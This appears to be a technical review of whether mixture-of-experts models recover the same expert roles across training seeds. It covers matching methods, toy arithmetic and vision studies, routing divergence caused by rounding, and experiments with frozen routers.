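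Soft matching compares the units of two networks using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods from one set of warehouses to another as cheaply as possible. A warehouse may divide its stock among several destinations, so a unit in one network can be matched to several units in the other. If both networks have the same number of units and every unit has equal weight, however, the best plan is an ordinary one-to-one matching. Two runs of the same MoE model have equal numbers of experts, so soft matching can reveal that one expert's role has been split among several only if the experts have unequal weights.

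Weighting by traffic is a natural choice. In the example, half of A1's stock then goes to B1 and half to B2, with an overlap of 1, while all of A2's and A3's stock goes to B3, with an overlap of 0.5. The average rises to 0.75, and the plan shows how the roles in one run correspond to those in the other.

Mutual information can also detect a split. Jerdee and colleagues point out that knowing a person's town is enough to identify their country, but not the other way round. Suppose run A has two equally busy experts and run B splits each of their roles evenly between two experts. Then I = 1, H(A) = 1 and H(B) = 2, so NMI is 0.67. Dividing I by H(A) gives 1, and dividing it by H(B) gives 0.5. These unequal results show that B's division is a finer version of A's, which the NMI alone doesn't show.

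Splitting doesn't explain every failed match. Li also tried to reproduce each feature's effect with a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, this raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560. This result doesn't show whether splits are more common among experts.

### A protocol for the three claims

The following procedure tests three claims: (a) a fixed index keeps its role, (b) the same roles return under new indices, and (c) only overall statistics return.

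1. Train several models from different seeds without a shared starting checkpoint, and state whether the data order also changed. Run them on the same text, and divide its documents into a pairing set and a scoring set.
2. Check the method on known cases. Renumber one model's experts and confirm that matching recovers the original order. Then compare each expert's profile on the pairing set with its own profile on the scoring set. This gives a ceiling, since a second run can hardly be expected to resemble the first more closely than the first resembles itself.
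3. To test (a), compare experts with equal indices and see whether they are more similar than random pairs. *A Permutation Test For Matching and its Asymptotic Distribution* describes this kind of test for exam copying, where any two exams are somewhat alike and the question is whether neighbours' exams are unusually so.
4. To test (b), match the experts on the pairing set, keep that pairing fixed, and measure their similarity on the scoring set. Repeat the whole procedure with shuffled data to get a baseline. Use traffic-weighted soft matching to look for splits and mergers, and ablate a sample of matched experts to see whether their effects agree.
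5. To test (c), compare summary figures such as the number of narrow experts or the NMI between experts and token classes within each run.

| Similarity at equal indices | Similarity after matching | Summary figures | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the ceiling | Near the ceiling | Similar | (a) |
| Same as random pairs | Near the ceiling | Similar | (b) |
| Same as random pairs | Same as shuffled baseline | Similar | (c) |
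| Same as random pairs | Same as shuffled baseline | Different | None |

A matched score between the baseline and the ceiling suggests that only some of the roles returned. With several seeds, a researcher can estimate how reliably each role returns. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) does this for SAEs by choosing one run as a reference and counting how many of the others contain a close match for each of its features. If one expert's role returned in nine of ten new runs and another role in the same layer returned in only one, their estimated reappearance probabilities would be 0.9 and 0.1, a difference that an average over the whole layer would hide.

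## Do the same roles return when the seed changes?

Some broad roles return, mainly in small models or models designed to encourage them, but how strongly the experts specialise can still differ a great deal between seeds. The question is open for ordinary language models because no published study appears to have trained several from scratch, matched their experts by the tokens they receive, and compared the result with a fair baseline.

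### A vision model with three teachers

The most favourable evidence comes from PRISM, the vision model that Tang and colleagues trained to imitate three larger models. The teachers are CLIP, which relates images to text, DINOv2, which captures texture and local detail, and SAM, which outlines objects. PRISM's layers 2, 5, 8 and 11 are MoE layers, each with 15 routed experts. The router selects three of them for each token, which here is a small patch of an image.

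The routing heatmaps from different seeds look alike once the experts are matched. The teachers mostly use different groups of experts, but share more of them in layer 11.

PRISM would have failed this test if one seed had separated the teachers and another had mixed them. But the heatmaps have only three classes, so they would match even if one run divided CLIP's work among its experts by colour and another by shape. The result supports a coarse version of claim (b), that the same roles return under new indices. This is hardly stronger than saying that each teacher gets about the same number of experts in every run.

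PRISM's router also has help that a language model's router lacks. Before it scores the experts, the layer adjusts the token's vector x according to the current teacher c:

x̂ = (1 + γ(c)) ⊙ x + β(c)

Here x has already been rescaled to a standard size, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and γ(c) and β(c) are vectors that the model learns for each teacher. Expert i's score therefore includes the term Wᵢβ(c), which depends on the teacher and not on the image. Suppose the image can move the expert's score by at most 3 in either direction, while this term adds 5 for CLIP and subtracts 5 for SAM. The expert then always scores at least 2 for CLIP and at most −2 for SAM, so the router can separate the teachers without using any information from the image.

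Training also favors separate experts for different teachers, because each step uses one teacher and the teachers can pull the same weights in opposite directions. In one run, Tang and colleagues checked all three pairs of teachers in each of the four MoE layers. The two teachers shared no active expert in 4 of these 12 cases early in training, and in 7 from the middle of training onward.

The seed comparison relies on heatmaps that readers have to judge by eye. The text gives no agreement score, chance baseline or number of seeds. Reporting the same count for every seed would have made the comparison quantitative. The comparison also describes the early layers as sharply divided and the deepest as mixed, but another appendix calls layer 2 "broad and diffuse" and layers 8 and 11 sharp. The broad separation of teachers probably recurs across seeds, but the layer-by-layer pattern needs measurement.

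### Learning to add seven

In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) measured specialisation seed by seed in much smaller models. They trained single-layer transformers in which one of four experts processes each token. The main task is to add 7 to a three-digit number, with the digits in reverse order so that carries run from left to right. For 593 + 7 = 600, the input is 3, 9, 5 and the correct output is 0, 0, 6, 0.

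For each output digit, the model has to add 7 if it is the ones digit, add 1 if a carry arrives, and otherwise copy the digit. Over all 1,000 possible inputs, 1,000 digits need +7, 777 need +1 and 2,223 need copying.

The two researchers trained networks with ordinary experts from five seeds and networks with gated experts, in which one set of internal values multiplies another, also from five seeds. They computed the normalised mutual information (NMI) between a token's expert and its operation. In each run, they also removed the expert that handled the most +7 digits.

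| Measure (mean ± standard deviation over five seeds) | Ordinary experts | Gated experts |
|---|---|---|
| NMI between expert and operation | 0.26 ± 0.18 | 0.28 ± 0.20 |
| Loss of accuracy on +7 digits after removal | 31 ± 17 points | 38 ± 12 points |
| Loss of accuracy on +1 digits after removal | 7 ± 6 points | 6 ± 7 points |

Random assignment gives an NMI of about 0.0008, and even the weakest seed scored ten times that. This is a low bar, as Smithline and Mascioli acknowledge, because ten times 0.0008 is only 0.008.

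Two hypothetical layers, each with four experts handling the same number of digits, give a better sense of scale. In the first, one expert gets exactly the +7 digits and the router spreads the rest at random over the others, giving an NMI of 0.47. In the second, one expert gets exactly the +7 digits, another gets all the +1 digits plus a few copies to fill its quota, and the last two get only copies, giving an NMI of 0.72. The average trained layer had a lower NMI than either.

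The averages hide large differences between seeds. Smithline and Mascioli report that one expert leaned towards +7 in every seed, but to varying degrees. In the most specialised run, one expert received 88% of the +7 digits and another received 87% of the +1 digits. In other runs the routing was much more diffuse.

The removal experiment shows that this lean matters. Removing the expert that handles the most +7 digits did several times more damage to +7 digits than to +1 digits, whereas removing an expert from a randomly routed layer should harm both about equally. A loss on +7 digits alone would prove little, because some expert must handle the most +7 digits even when routing is random.

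NMI varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 70% of its mean, so it doesn't support claim (c), that overall statistics return. Even a steady value would have supported only that claim, because NMI is computed separately for each run. Yet one role did return in a weak form. A researcher who retrained this model could expect an expert that leans towards +7, but couldn't predict how exclusive it would be.

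The differences in specialisation between seeds seem to depend on something that the seed fixes. Smithline and Mascioli repeated the gated runs with a different activation function, the simple formula that each neuron applies to its input. The average NMI was 0.253 with one function and 0.256 with the other. Each seed's NMI was also almost the same with both functions, so a seed that produced strong specialisation with one did so with the other.

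The researchers attribute this to the initial weights, which can give one expert an early lead in the feedback loop described earlier. But they didn't vary the initial weights and the order of the training examples separately, so the order could also have contributed if the seed controlled it.

The models also learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113, but on this task the routing showed no relation to the structure of the input. Smithline and Mascioli conclude that experts specialise when a task consists of separate operations, but not when it has a continuous algebraic structure. The experts may have divided the task in a way the researchers didn't measure, but there was no recognisable role to look for in another seed.

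### A steady role for the layer, with unsteady experts

Smithline and Mascioli mainly studied the MoE layer as a whole. A transformer also has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text. To see how the two layers divide the computation, Smithline and Mascioli removed the whole feed-forward part, including the experts, and measured how many digits the model still got right when adding 7. All the models had accuracy at or near 100% before the removal.

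| Feed-forward part during training | Accuracy after removing it |
|---|---|
| Dense network | 11.9% ± 3.6 |
| Dense network as narrow as one expert | 23.7% ± 5.3 |
| Four experts, one per token, learned router | 44.3% ± 12.5 |
| Four experts, one per token, frozen random router | 49.1% ± 9.5 |
| Four experts, two per token, learned router | 18.7% |

With one expert per token, attention learned to do much more of the task. The four experts together are about as large as the dense network, so each token can use only a quarter of the feed-forward neurons. This limit explains about 12 points of the increase, judging by a narrow dense network with the same limit. The other 21 points or so come from dividing the tokens among separate experts. Letting each token use two experts removed most of the effect.

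The frozen router is the most informative case because its weights stay at their random starting values, so it never learns where to send tokens. The shift towards attention was still about as large as with a learned router, and the gap of about 5 points is well within the variation between seeds. A new seed gives a frozen router new random weights, and therefore a new way of dividing tokens, but attention still takes over a similar share of the work. The layer's role can therefore remain stable while the roles of its experts change.

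Experts can still specialise when the router is frozen, however. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) tested two controls. Picking experts at random for every token almost eliminated the link between a token's category and its expert, but freezing the router while the rest of the model learned left a weaker link. The paper suggests that the model can adjust its token vectors so that the router's fixed boundaries separate them usefully. In principle, the same roles could therefore return even when each seed has a different random router.

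The numbering problem also affects the attention layer, which contains several parallel parts called heads. Head 1 in one run needn't correspond to head 1 in another. Smithline and Mascioli ranked the heads within each run by how much they contributed to the correct answer, then averaged over seeds. At the tens and hundreds digits, the top head supplied about 29% of the heads' total contribution in dense models and 63% in MoE models. Ranking avoids the numbering problem, but it supports only claim (c), because the dominant heads may do different things in different runs.

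Even the layer's role depended on the task. On the remainder task, accuracy without the feed-forward part was 7.5% for MoE models and 1.3% for dense ones. On a counting task, there was no real difference (12.0% and 11.5%). Learned routers also had advantages that the removal test doesn't measure. On the remainder task, all five models with learned routers reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems, typically after about 10,000 passes through the data. Only four of the five models with frozen routers reached 99%, typically after about 27,500 passes.

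### Blending two trained networks

Another way to look for matching experts is to average the weights of two networks and see whether the blend still works. If expert 3 in one network does the job of expert 7 in the other, averaging expert 3 with expert 3 should do damage that correct matching avoids. The damage is called the loss barrier. For two sets of weights θ_A and θ_B, with loss L, it is:

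B = the largest value, for t from 0 to 1, of L(tθ_A + (1 − t)θ_B) − [tL(θ_A) + (1 − t)L(θ_B)]

The term in brackets is the loss the blend would have if loss changed linearly from one network to the other. The barrier is how far the blend's actual loss rises above that.

The two-expert layer from an earlier section shows how matching helps. Its scores are 2x and −x, and its experts output 3x and x + 1. An equivalent layer has the experts in the opposite order and adds x + 4 to every score. The table compares blends halfway between the two layers.

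| Layer | Scores | Experts' outputs | Layer's output at x = 1 | Layer's output at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2x, −x | 3x, x + 1 | 2.95 | −0.14 |
| Blend by index | x + 2, x + 2 | 2x + 0.5, 2x + 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Blend after matching | 2.5x + 2, −0.5x + 2 | 3x, x + 1 | 2.95 | −0.14 |

Blending the layers by index turns both experts into the same compromise. With average squared error at these two inputs as the loss, either layer alone has a loss of 0 and the blend has a loss of about 1.0. If the experts are matched first, the blend computes exactly the original function, so there is no loss barrier.

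Tran and colleagues ran this test on image classifiers and on GPT-2, an early language model. They replaced the feed-forward network in the first layer, the last layer or every layer with randomly initialised experts. For each design, they trained the new parts from three seeds and tested blends of each pair at 25 evenly spaced points. After matching both the experts and the neurons inside them, they found low-loss paths in all these settings. This held with dense gating, with two experts per token and with an added shared expert.

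Further tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With dense gating, matching cut the barrier roughly tenfold. Even after the team had aligned the neurons inside the experts, putting the experts in a poor order could leave the barrier almost as high as with no alignment. In models with four experts, the team's chosen orders averaged between 0.09 and 3.4 on a scale where 0 is the best possible order and 100 is no alignment.

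If the experts in one run had no counterparts in the other, no reordering should have helped this much. The result supports claim (b), but under conditions that favour it. Tran's team trained only the MoE weights, inside a shared network. That network had learned to work with its original feed-forward parts, so both sets of experts had to do the job those parts had done.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) cites these experiments as showing that independently trained MoE models reach the same low-loss region. That description is too broad, because most of each network was shared from the start. Models trained entirely from scratch generally have different internal coordinates, and reordering the experts can't correct for that.

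A low barrier is also indirect evidence about roles. Tran and colleagues found that changes to deeper layers disturb the network less. If a layer has little influence on the loss, averaging two poorly matched experts there may barely raise it. The experiments show that experts are interchangeable enough to average, but they do not show which inputs each expert handles or whether removing it would have the same effect in both runs.

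### A hundred toy models

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* has by far the most training runs, but it pooled the experts from different runs instead of matching them across runs. Its toy models compress a list of 100 input features and then try to reconstruct it, using one expert per input. 100 models had a standard random start, and in another 100, each expert's router row initially pointed at a chosen set of features. The table sorts the experts by how many features they represented cleanly, meaning with little interference from other features.

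| Features represented cleanly | Experts with a standard start | Experts with chosen features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 461 | 335 |
| 1 | 387 | 382 |
| 2 | 138 | 227 |
| 3 | 13 | 47 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

How training starts clearly affects specialisation. Across all features, models average about 7 clean representations each with a standard start and 10 with chosen features.

This only partly tests claim (c), because the table pools 1,000 experts. An average of 7 could mean 7 in every model, or 2 in some and 12 in others. For claim (b), the counts could be the same whether every model picked the same 7 features or each picked 7 at random. Two models picking at random would share only about 0.5 features on average.

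A smaller experiment in the same paper, with 20 features of unequal importance and four experts, helps explain where the roles come from. When the researchers assigned five random features to each row of the router's starting weights, every expert cleanly represented only the most important of its five. The data determined which features were worth representing, but which expert got them depended on those starting weights.

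This also suggests a way to make claim (a), that a fixed index keeps its role, true by design. In another version, each of the four router rows started with a single feature, and each expert ended up representing only that feature. A developer who always started expert 3 on the same feature could reasonably expect it to represent that feature after retraining.

### Language models trained from scratch

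Several teams have trained MoE language models from more than one seed, but most compared only how well the models predict text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) trained a small MoE model from five sets of initial weights on the same data. Its average loss on C4, a collection of web text, was 4.53, with a standard deviation of 0.01. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) also used five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.01 around a loss of 5.57. The seed hardly affects the overall quality of these models, but loss doesn't measure whether their experts take on the same roles. Both teams had the kind of models needed to test this by matching experts across seeds.

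*Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* assigns semantic and grammatical categories to experts in a layer of 256, but it compares its three seeds only through average specialisation scores. These scores were also similar for two types of router, a similarity the paper attributes to their shared training recipe.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* comes closest to a direct test. It compares two language models trained from different seeds, each with 1,024 experts, and pairs experts by the words their outputs promote. These words overlapped about 500 times as much in the best-matched pairs as in random pairs, but the paired experts' raw weights were no more similar than chance. The difference in weights is unsurprising because the two models have different internal coordinates.

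What the figure of 500 means depends on the baseline. Suppose each expert's list contains ten words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Two lists then share 0.002 words on average. But if one expert is compared with 1,024 candidates, its best match will share at least one word with it about 87% of the time. The best match therefore shares about 0.87 words on average, more than 400 times the overlap of a random pair, even though no role has returned. A fair baseline would also search for the best match among unrelated experts.

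Even a strong result of this kind would cover only the output half of a role, because two experts can promote the same words while receiving different tokens. For example, one might promote city names after "flew to", while the other might promote them in addresses.

Any such comparison would also need to allow for noise. Xin found that merely splitting the same run differently across processors changed most routing decisions, so a new seed can't be expected to route every token the same way.

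### Why the results differ

The routers in these studies received very different amounts of help. PRISM's router receives the teacher's identity, the same label the researchers later used to describe the experts. A language model's router receives no such label, and it may not divide its inputs into the categories researchers use to describe its experts.

In *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025) trained a model to reconstruct sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. In one version, they used labels to train the router to follow these five categories, which fixes the roles in advance. In the other, the router learned its own groups without labels. Those groups had a correlation of 0.80 with the categories, but the version without labels reconstructed the sketches best with about seven experts.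 Its test error was about 15.7, compared with 16.6 for the version with labels.

Clear categories in the data make some similarity between runs likely, but they don't fully determine how the experts divide the data. With seven experts and five categories, the router has to split some categories or form groups that cut across them. Cats are a natural category to split, since some people draw only the face and others draw the whole body, but another seed might split the face category instead. Nikolic and colleagues averaged the reconstruction error over several seeds and didn't compare the groups each seed produced.

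The sizes of the groups may also matter in the arithmetic task. Digits that need +7 make up exactly a quarter of the output, and the training rule pushed the four experts towards equal shares, so one expert could take all of these digits and fill its share exactly. The router could also recognise them easily, because they always occur in the first output position. Copying makes up 56% of the output, so at least three balanced experts have to share it, and many ways of dividing it are about equally good. This may be why +7 was the role that kept returning, though Smithline and Mascioli didn't test the explanation. Changing the number of experts to three or five would be a simple way to test it.

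Shared weights also help the same roles return. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, the frozen parts of the network gave both runs the same coordinates and left their experts the same things to learn. Smithline and Mascioli trained the whole model, so attention could develop differently in each run and change what the experts had left to learn. The stronger resemblance between Tran and colleagues' runs may be due as much to the surrounding network as to the experts.

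Having more experts can make the same roles either more or less likely to return. The theorems on clustered data suggest that a layer with more spare experts is less likely to miss a distinct group in the data. But it can also divide each group in more ways. A search among many experts will also find better matches by chance. PRISM had 15 experts for three teachers, and the arithmetic models had four for three operations. A language model with hundreds of experts has to divide a far larger set of words, subjects and styles. In such a model, a few large roles might return while most of the smaller ones change, and a single average over the layer would not show this.

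## Can different divisions of labour work equally well?

In small models, different divisions of labour can largely work equally well. Runs that send most tokens to different sets of experts can end with almost the same loss, so there is no obvious reason for training to recover one particular set of roles. But experts aren't interchangeable after training, and sending a model's tokens to different experts can considerably harm its performance.

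### How a rounding error leads to a different model

The most detailed evidence comes from Xin, who trained 70 small MoE language models and 10 dense ones. The standard MoE model had about 25 million parameters and six layers, with 16 experts per layer and four active per token. Most runs kept the same initial weights and data order and changed one detail, often the layout, which is how a program splits the work across processors.

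A new layout changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each sum rounds back to 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01.

Two runs with the same layout were bit-for-bit identical. Any change to the arithmetic, even adjusting one weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, produced a clearly different model. The table compares the finished models with a reference run. A routing decision is the four experts selected for one token in one layer.

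| What changed | Difference in predictions (KL) | Same top prediction | Routing decisions that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the data | 0.512 | 59.0% | 96% |
| Seed for the initial weights | 0.350 | 66.4% | not comparable |
| One weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.283 | 68.5% | 93% |
| Layout (average of eight) | 0.280 | 68.9% | 92% |
| Number of processor threads | 0.277 | 68.9% | 92% |

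The models' quality hardly changed. The final loss ranged from 4.576 to 4.610 for the reference and the eight layouts, and from 4.582 to 4.626 for four new seeds. The predictions diverged gradually. After eight training steps, a new layout had changed them about one 25-millionth as much as a new seed had. By the end of training, at step 1,221, it had changed them 80% as much.

The 92% figure overstates how much the routing differs, because a decision counts as different if even one of the four experts changes. If all sets of four were equally likely, two unrelated runs would pick the same set once in 1,820 decisions, but these runs did so about 8% of the time. Their routing therefore still matched somewhat by expert index, which makes sense because expert 3 started with the same weights in every layout.

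### Near-ties in the router

The divergence starts at near-ties, where the last chosen expert and the best rejected one have almost equal scores. In the four-expert example at the start of this report, the scores were 2, 1.5, 3 and −1, and the router kept the top two, experts 3 and 1. Expert 1 scored 0.5 higher than expert 2, the best rejected expert.

Yu and colleagues prove that the selection can't change if every score moves by less than half the selected expert's lead over the runner-up. If expert 1 leads expert 2 by 0.5, expert 1 stays selected even if its score falls and expert 2's rises, as long as each moves by less than 0.25. But if the scores were 2 and 1.9999, opposite moves of just over 0.00005 would select expert 2 instead.

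Xin divides the lead by the spread of the token's scores and calls the result the margin. A near-tie has a margin below 0.01. If the spread is the standard deviation, the margin in the example is 0.5/1.47 = 0.34, which is too large for rounding to matter.

When a near-tie flips, the layer's output jumps. In the example, expert 1 had a weight of 0.27. If expert 2's score were almost the same, a rounding error could shift that weight to expert 2. In a dense layer, a tiny change in the input changes the output only slightly. The flip also affects training, since expert 2 now learns from the token instead of expert 1. Both experts and their router rows then change slightly, which can flip further routing decisions.

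Xin's measurements fit this account. At step 8, a randomly chosen flipped decision had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one 97% to 100% of the time (the AUC, which would be 50% if margins didn't matter). At step 16, a new layout had flipped at most 0.1% of decisions in the standard model, and the flipped decisions had a median margin 380 to 700 times smaller than the others. From step 128 onward, the AUC was only about 60% and most decisions differed, including many that had never been close.

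The size of the first disturbance hardly affected the outcome. In some runs, each processor applied the load-balancing or capacity rules to its own tokens instead of the whole batch. By step 8, this had changed the predictions about 400 times as much as a new layout had, but the final difference was almost the same, at 0.282.

### Are smaller experts less stable?

Xin also varied the number of experts from 8 to 64 while keeping the model's total and active size constant. Each setting had one run with a changed layout.

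| Experts (active per token) | Near-ties early in training | Routing decisions that differ at the end | Difference in predictions, relative to a new seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (2) | 2.7% | 68% | 0.80 |
| 16 (4) | 6.6% | 94% | 0.81 |
| 32 (8) | 11.9% | 100% | 0.85 |
| 64 (16) | 23.3% | 100% | 0.81 |

With more experts, scores lie closer together and near-ties become more common. Routing also seems to become much less reproducible, but the measure could explain most of that change, because it counts a decision as different if any selected expert differs. With eight experts, both runs selected the same pair in 32% of decisions, as we would expect if each selected expert independently had a 57% chance of being selected in the other run too (0.57² ≈ 0.32). The same chance would make about 90% of decisions differ with four active experts, 99% with eight and nearly 100% with sixteen. Individual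 choices may therefore have been about equally stable at every size.

The predictions drifted about equally far at every size. Xin infers from this that many small experts are largely interchangeable, since a token that goes to a different expert still gets a similar result. The inference needs more evidence, because the two results come from different models, and each model sends the token to experts it has trained on similar tokens. Testing interchangeability would require sending the token to another expert within the same model.

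### Dense models and late changes

The dense control shows how much the router contributes. With 32-bit arithmetic, a new layout changed a dense model's predictions only 12% as much as a new seed did, compared with 58% as much with coarser 16-bit arithmetic. For the MoE model, the figure stayed near 80% at both precisions.

The predictions of dense models from different seeds differed by 0.365, slightly more than the 0.350 for MoE models, even though dense models have no experts that could change roles. A large difference in predictions is therefore not evidence that experts have divided the work differently.

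The timing of the disturbance mattered more than its size. Xin saved the reference run at two points and continued it with a new layout or a slightly altered weight:

| Point of change | Difference in predictions at the end | Relative to a new seed | Routing decisions that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of training | 0.12–0.13 | about 35% | 58–61% |
| 84% of training | 0.007 | about 2% | 15% |

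The later change had less time to spread, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. A layout that differed from the start produced a difference of about 0.07 within 128 steps, while the late change produced a tenth of that difference in 197 steps. This agrees with other evidence that much of the division forms early. However, Xin tested only two points and kept the learning rate from falling, whereas most developers lower it towards the end of training.

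### What comparing experts by index can't show

Xin compared experts by index, which tests claim (a), that a fixed index keeps its role. This is a fair test for the layout runs because they all started from the same weights. But if experts 3 and 7 swapped roles during training, every token they handle would count as routed differently even though both roles survived. The high rate of differing decisions is therefore compatible with claim (b), that the same roles return under new indices.

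The same gap affects Xin's loss barriers, which were about 0.42 between layouts and 3.5 between seeds. A barrier of 3.5 would raise the loss from 4.6 to about 8.1, not far below the 9.8 at the start of training. Xin didn't match the experts or the neurons inside them before averaging, and Tran and colleagues found that matching could lower barriers roughly tenfold when most of the network was shared. But expert numbering is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because dense models, which have no experts, had a barrier of 3.6 between seeds.

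A direct test would use shared tokens to pair experts in the reference run with experts in a layout run, then measure how much the pairing raises agreement on new text. If agreement rose close to its ceiling, the runs would have learned the same roles but numbered the experts differently. If it barely rose, they would have divided the work differently and still reached equal loss. Either result would describe models very early in training, since the experts' roles may not have fully formed after only 20 million tokens.

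### Five routing designs

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* varies the routing method instead of the arithmetic. Its models have 1,024 tiny experts per layer. The router reduces each token's vector to 64 numbers and picks the experts whose own 64 numbers point in the most similar direction. The five designs differ in how they use these scores:

| Design | How it selects experts | Perplexity (mean ± standard deviation over three seeds) |
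|---|---|---|
| Wide | 12 experts at once | 34.22 ± 0.25 |
| Wide, scaled | the same, with one learned number multiplying the output | 34.10 ± 0.08 |
| Deep | three rounds of four experts, with new scores after each round | 34.65 ± 0.03 |
| Deep, decoupled | the same, with separate scoring weights for each round | 34.05 ± 0.10 |
| Uneven | one to four rounds, depending on the layer | 34.60 ± 0.12 |

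All 15 runs had a perplexity between 33.93 and 34.72. The study used an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a chosen margin, because an ordinary significance test can miss a difference when there is too little data. All ten pairs of designs were equivalent within a margin of about one point of perplexity.

The "equivalent" designs still differed in performance. Every Wide run did better than every Deep run, and the gap between the best and worst designs was five times the typical variation between seeds. In the same study, an ordinary linear router reached 32.76 with about five times as many routing parameters. The Wide design reached 33.14 when given a similar number, so most of the linear router's advantage came from its size.

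These results show that several ways of selecting experts lead to similar quality. But the study didn't compare which tokens each design grouped together, so the designs could have divided the work into much the same roles.

A version that assigned experts by a fixed formula based on a token's position gives better evidence, since its router couldn't group tokens by meaning. Its perplexity was 36.04, only 6% higher than the best Wide run's. This was a single run of a small model, and Falke and colleagues warn that routing methods often perform alike at small sizes even when they behave differently in large models.

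### Routers that never learn

A learned router provides a division of labour that is both consistent and well chosen, and an older experiment separates these two properties. Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices*, trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2, with four experts per layer and two active per token. They trained one version with a learned router, one with a router frozen at its random starting weights, and one with new random router weights at every training step. The table gives the perplexity of each version on Wikipedia in four languages and on OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages.

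| Router | Wikipedia | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 9.91 | 22.63 |
| Frozen at random weights | 9.81 | 22.69 |
| New random weights at every step | 11.75 | 26.88 |
| None (dense model with as many active parameters) | 10.83 | 24.39 |

The frozen router did as well as the learned one, while constant reshuffling made the MoE model worse than a dense model of the same active size. Experts evidently need to keep receiving similar tokens, but a router can do this without learning. Each version had only one run, so the small differences between the frozen and learned routers mean little, but the damage from reshuffling is much larger.

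However, as Fan and colleagues point out, the rest of the network can adapt its token vectors to a frozen router. Suppose a frozen router sends every token whose vector has a positive first entry to expert 1. The earlier layers can learn to make that entry positive for digits and negative for everything else, so that expert 1 becomes a digit expert. Equal loss with a frozen router could therefore mean that many divisions work equally well, or that the earlier layers learned to produce a division similar to the one a trained router would have found.

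*Self-Routing* (2026) reports a similar result with a different method. Its router reads the expert scores from certain entries of the token's vector. Even when the researchers chose those entries at random before training, the models stayed competitive with models that had a learned router. Random routing did substantially worse. Smithline and Mascioli's frozen routers also performed nearly as well as learned ones on the arithmetic task.

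Some divisions are nevertheless worse for prediction than others, and one that looks natural to people can be worse than a learned one. When Falke and colleagues applied their hand-built language rule to every token, including digits and punctuation, instead of half, the model did worse than those with fully learned routing. Fan and colleagues assigned whole sequences to experts by language and got a perplexity of 11.72, slightly worse than the 11.61 of a learned router that made one choice per sequence.

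### Different weights, same output

A network can use the same experts differently and get identical results, because more than one set of weights can give the same weighted sum. Yu and colleagues work out when this happens for a single input.

Let V be a table whose columns are the outputs of E experts, each a vector of d numbers, and let q be the list of their weights. Suppose there is a list of changes a, not all zero, such that:

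Va = 0 and Σaᵢ = 0

Then for any number t:

V(q + ta) = Vq + tVa = Vq

The new weights q + ta still add up to 1 and give the same output. If every weight in q is positive, the new weights are also positive when t is small enough. The two conditions on a give d + 1 equations in E unknowns, so a nonzero solution exists whenever E is greater than d + 1.

For example, suppose four experts output 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Then d = 1 and E = 4, and a = (1, −1, −1, 1) meets both conditions.

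| Weights of the four experts | Layer's output |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.5 |

The last two rows each use two experts and share none. A researcher who compared only the routing would find no overlap, even though the rest of the model would receive the same number from both.

The guarantee rarely applies to language models, because their token vectors usually have far more entries than a layer has experts. Xin's standard model had 16 experts per layer and vectors with 256 entries. Even the 1,024 experts in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* are slightly too few, since the vectors there also have 1,024 entries. Suitable weights can exist without the guarantee, for instance if two experts give the same output for a token. But changes that work for one token generally don't work for another, so a router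 would have to produce the right changes for each token. The algebra shows that routing can vary without affecting the output, but not how often this happens in trained models.

### Does equal loss make experts interchangeable?

The four experts in the example also show that equal results don't imply interchangeable experts. Each expert gives a different output, and only certain combinations are interchangeable. Replacing the expert that outputs 0 with the one that outputs 3 would change the sum.

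The same is true of whole divisions. In an earlier example, the first model's Java expert also handled geometry, while the second's also handled algebra. The two models could have exactly the same loss. But if someone moved the second model's Java expert into the first model, that expert would receive geometry tokens it had never learned to handle.

Two models with equal average loss can do well on different tokens. If one model gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the correct tokens in two places, and another gives 0.2 and 0.8, their average loss is the same. Xin's layout runs had nearly equal losses, but their most likely next tokens differed 31% of the time.

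*UniPool* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how experts stop being interchangeable. The smallest model had 12 layers and 96 experts, enough for eight per layer. In some versions, every layer could use all 96 experts for the first 2,000 of the 60,000 training steps. Each expert then belonged to a single layer for the rest of the run.

| How layers got their experts | Test loss |
|---|---|
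| Standard model, eight each from the start | 1.9317 |
| Random assignment from the start | 1.9319 |
| Random assignment after 2,000 shared steps | 1.9173 |
| Assignment by early use, after 2,000 shared steps | 1.9040 and 1.9017 (two seeds) |

Assigning experts to layers at random made no difference at the start of training, as expected from the symmetry argument for experts with random initial weights, but it led to worse results when done after 3% of training. The models that kept each expert in a layer that had been using it did better by at least 0.013, more than five times the variation between seeds. The randomly assigned experts didn't catch up even after 58,000 more steps. Random assignment after shared training was run only once, and the experiment tested which layer an expert works in, not which tokens it receives there.

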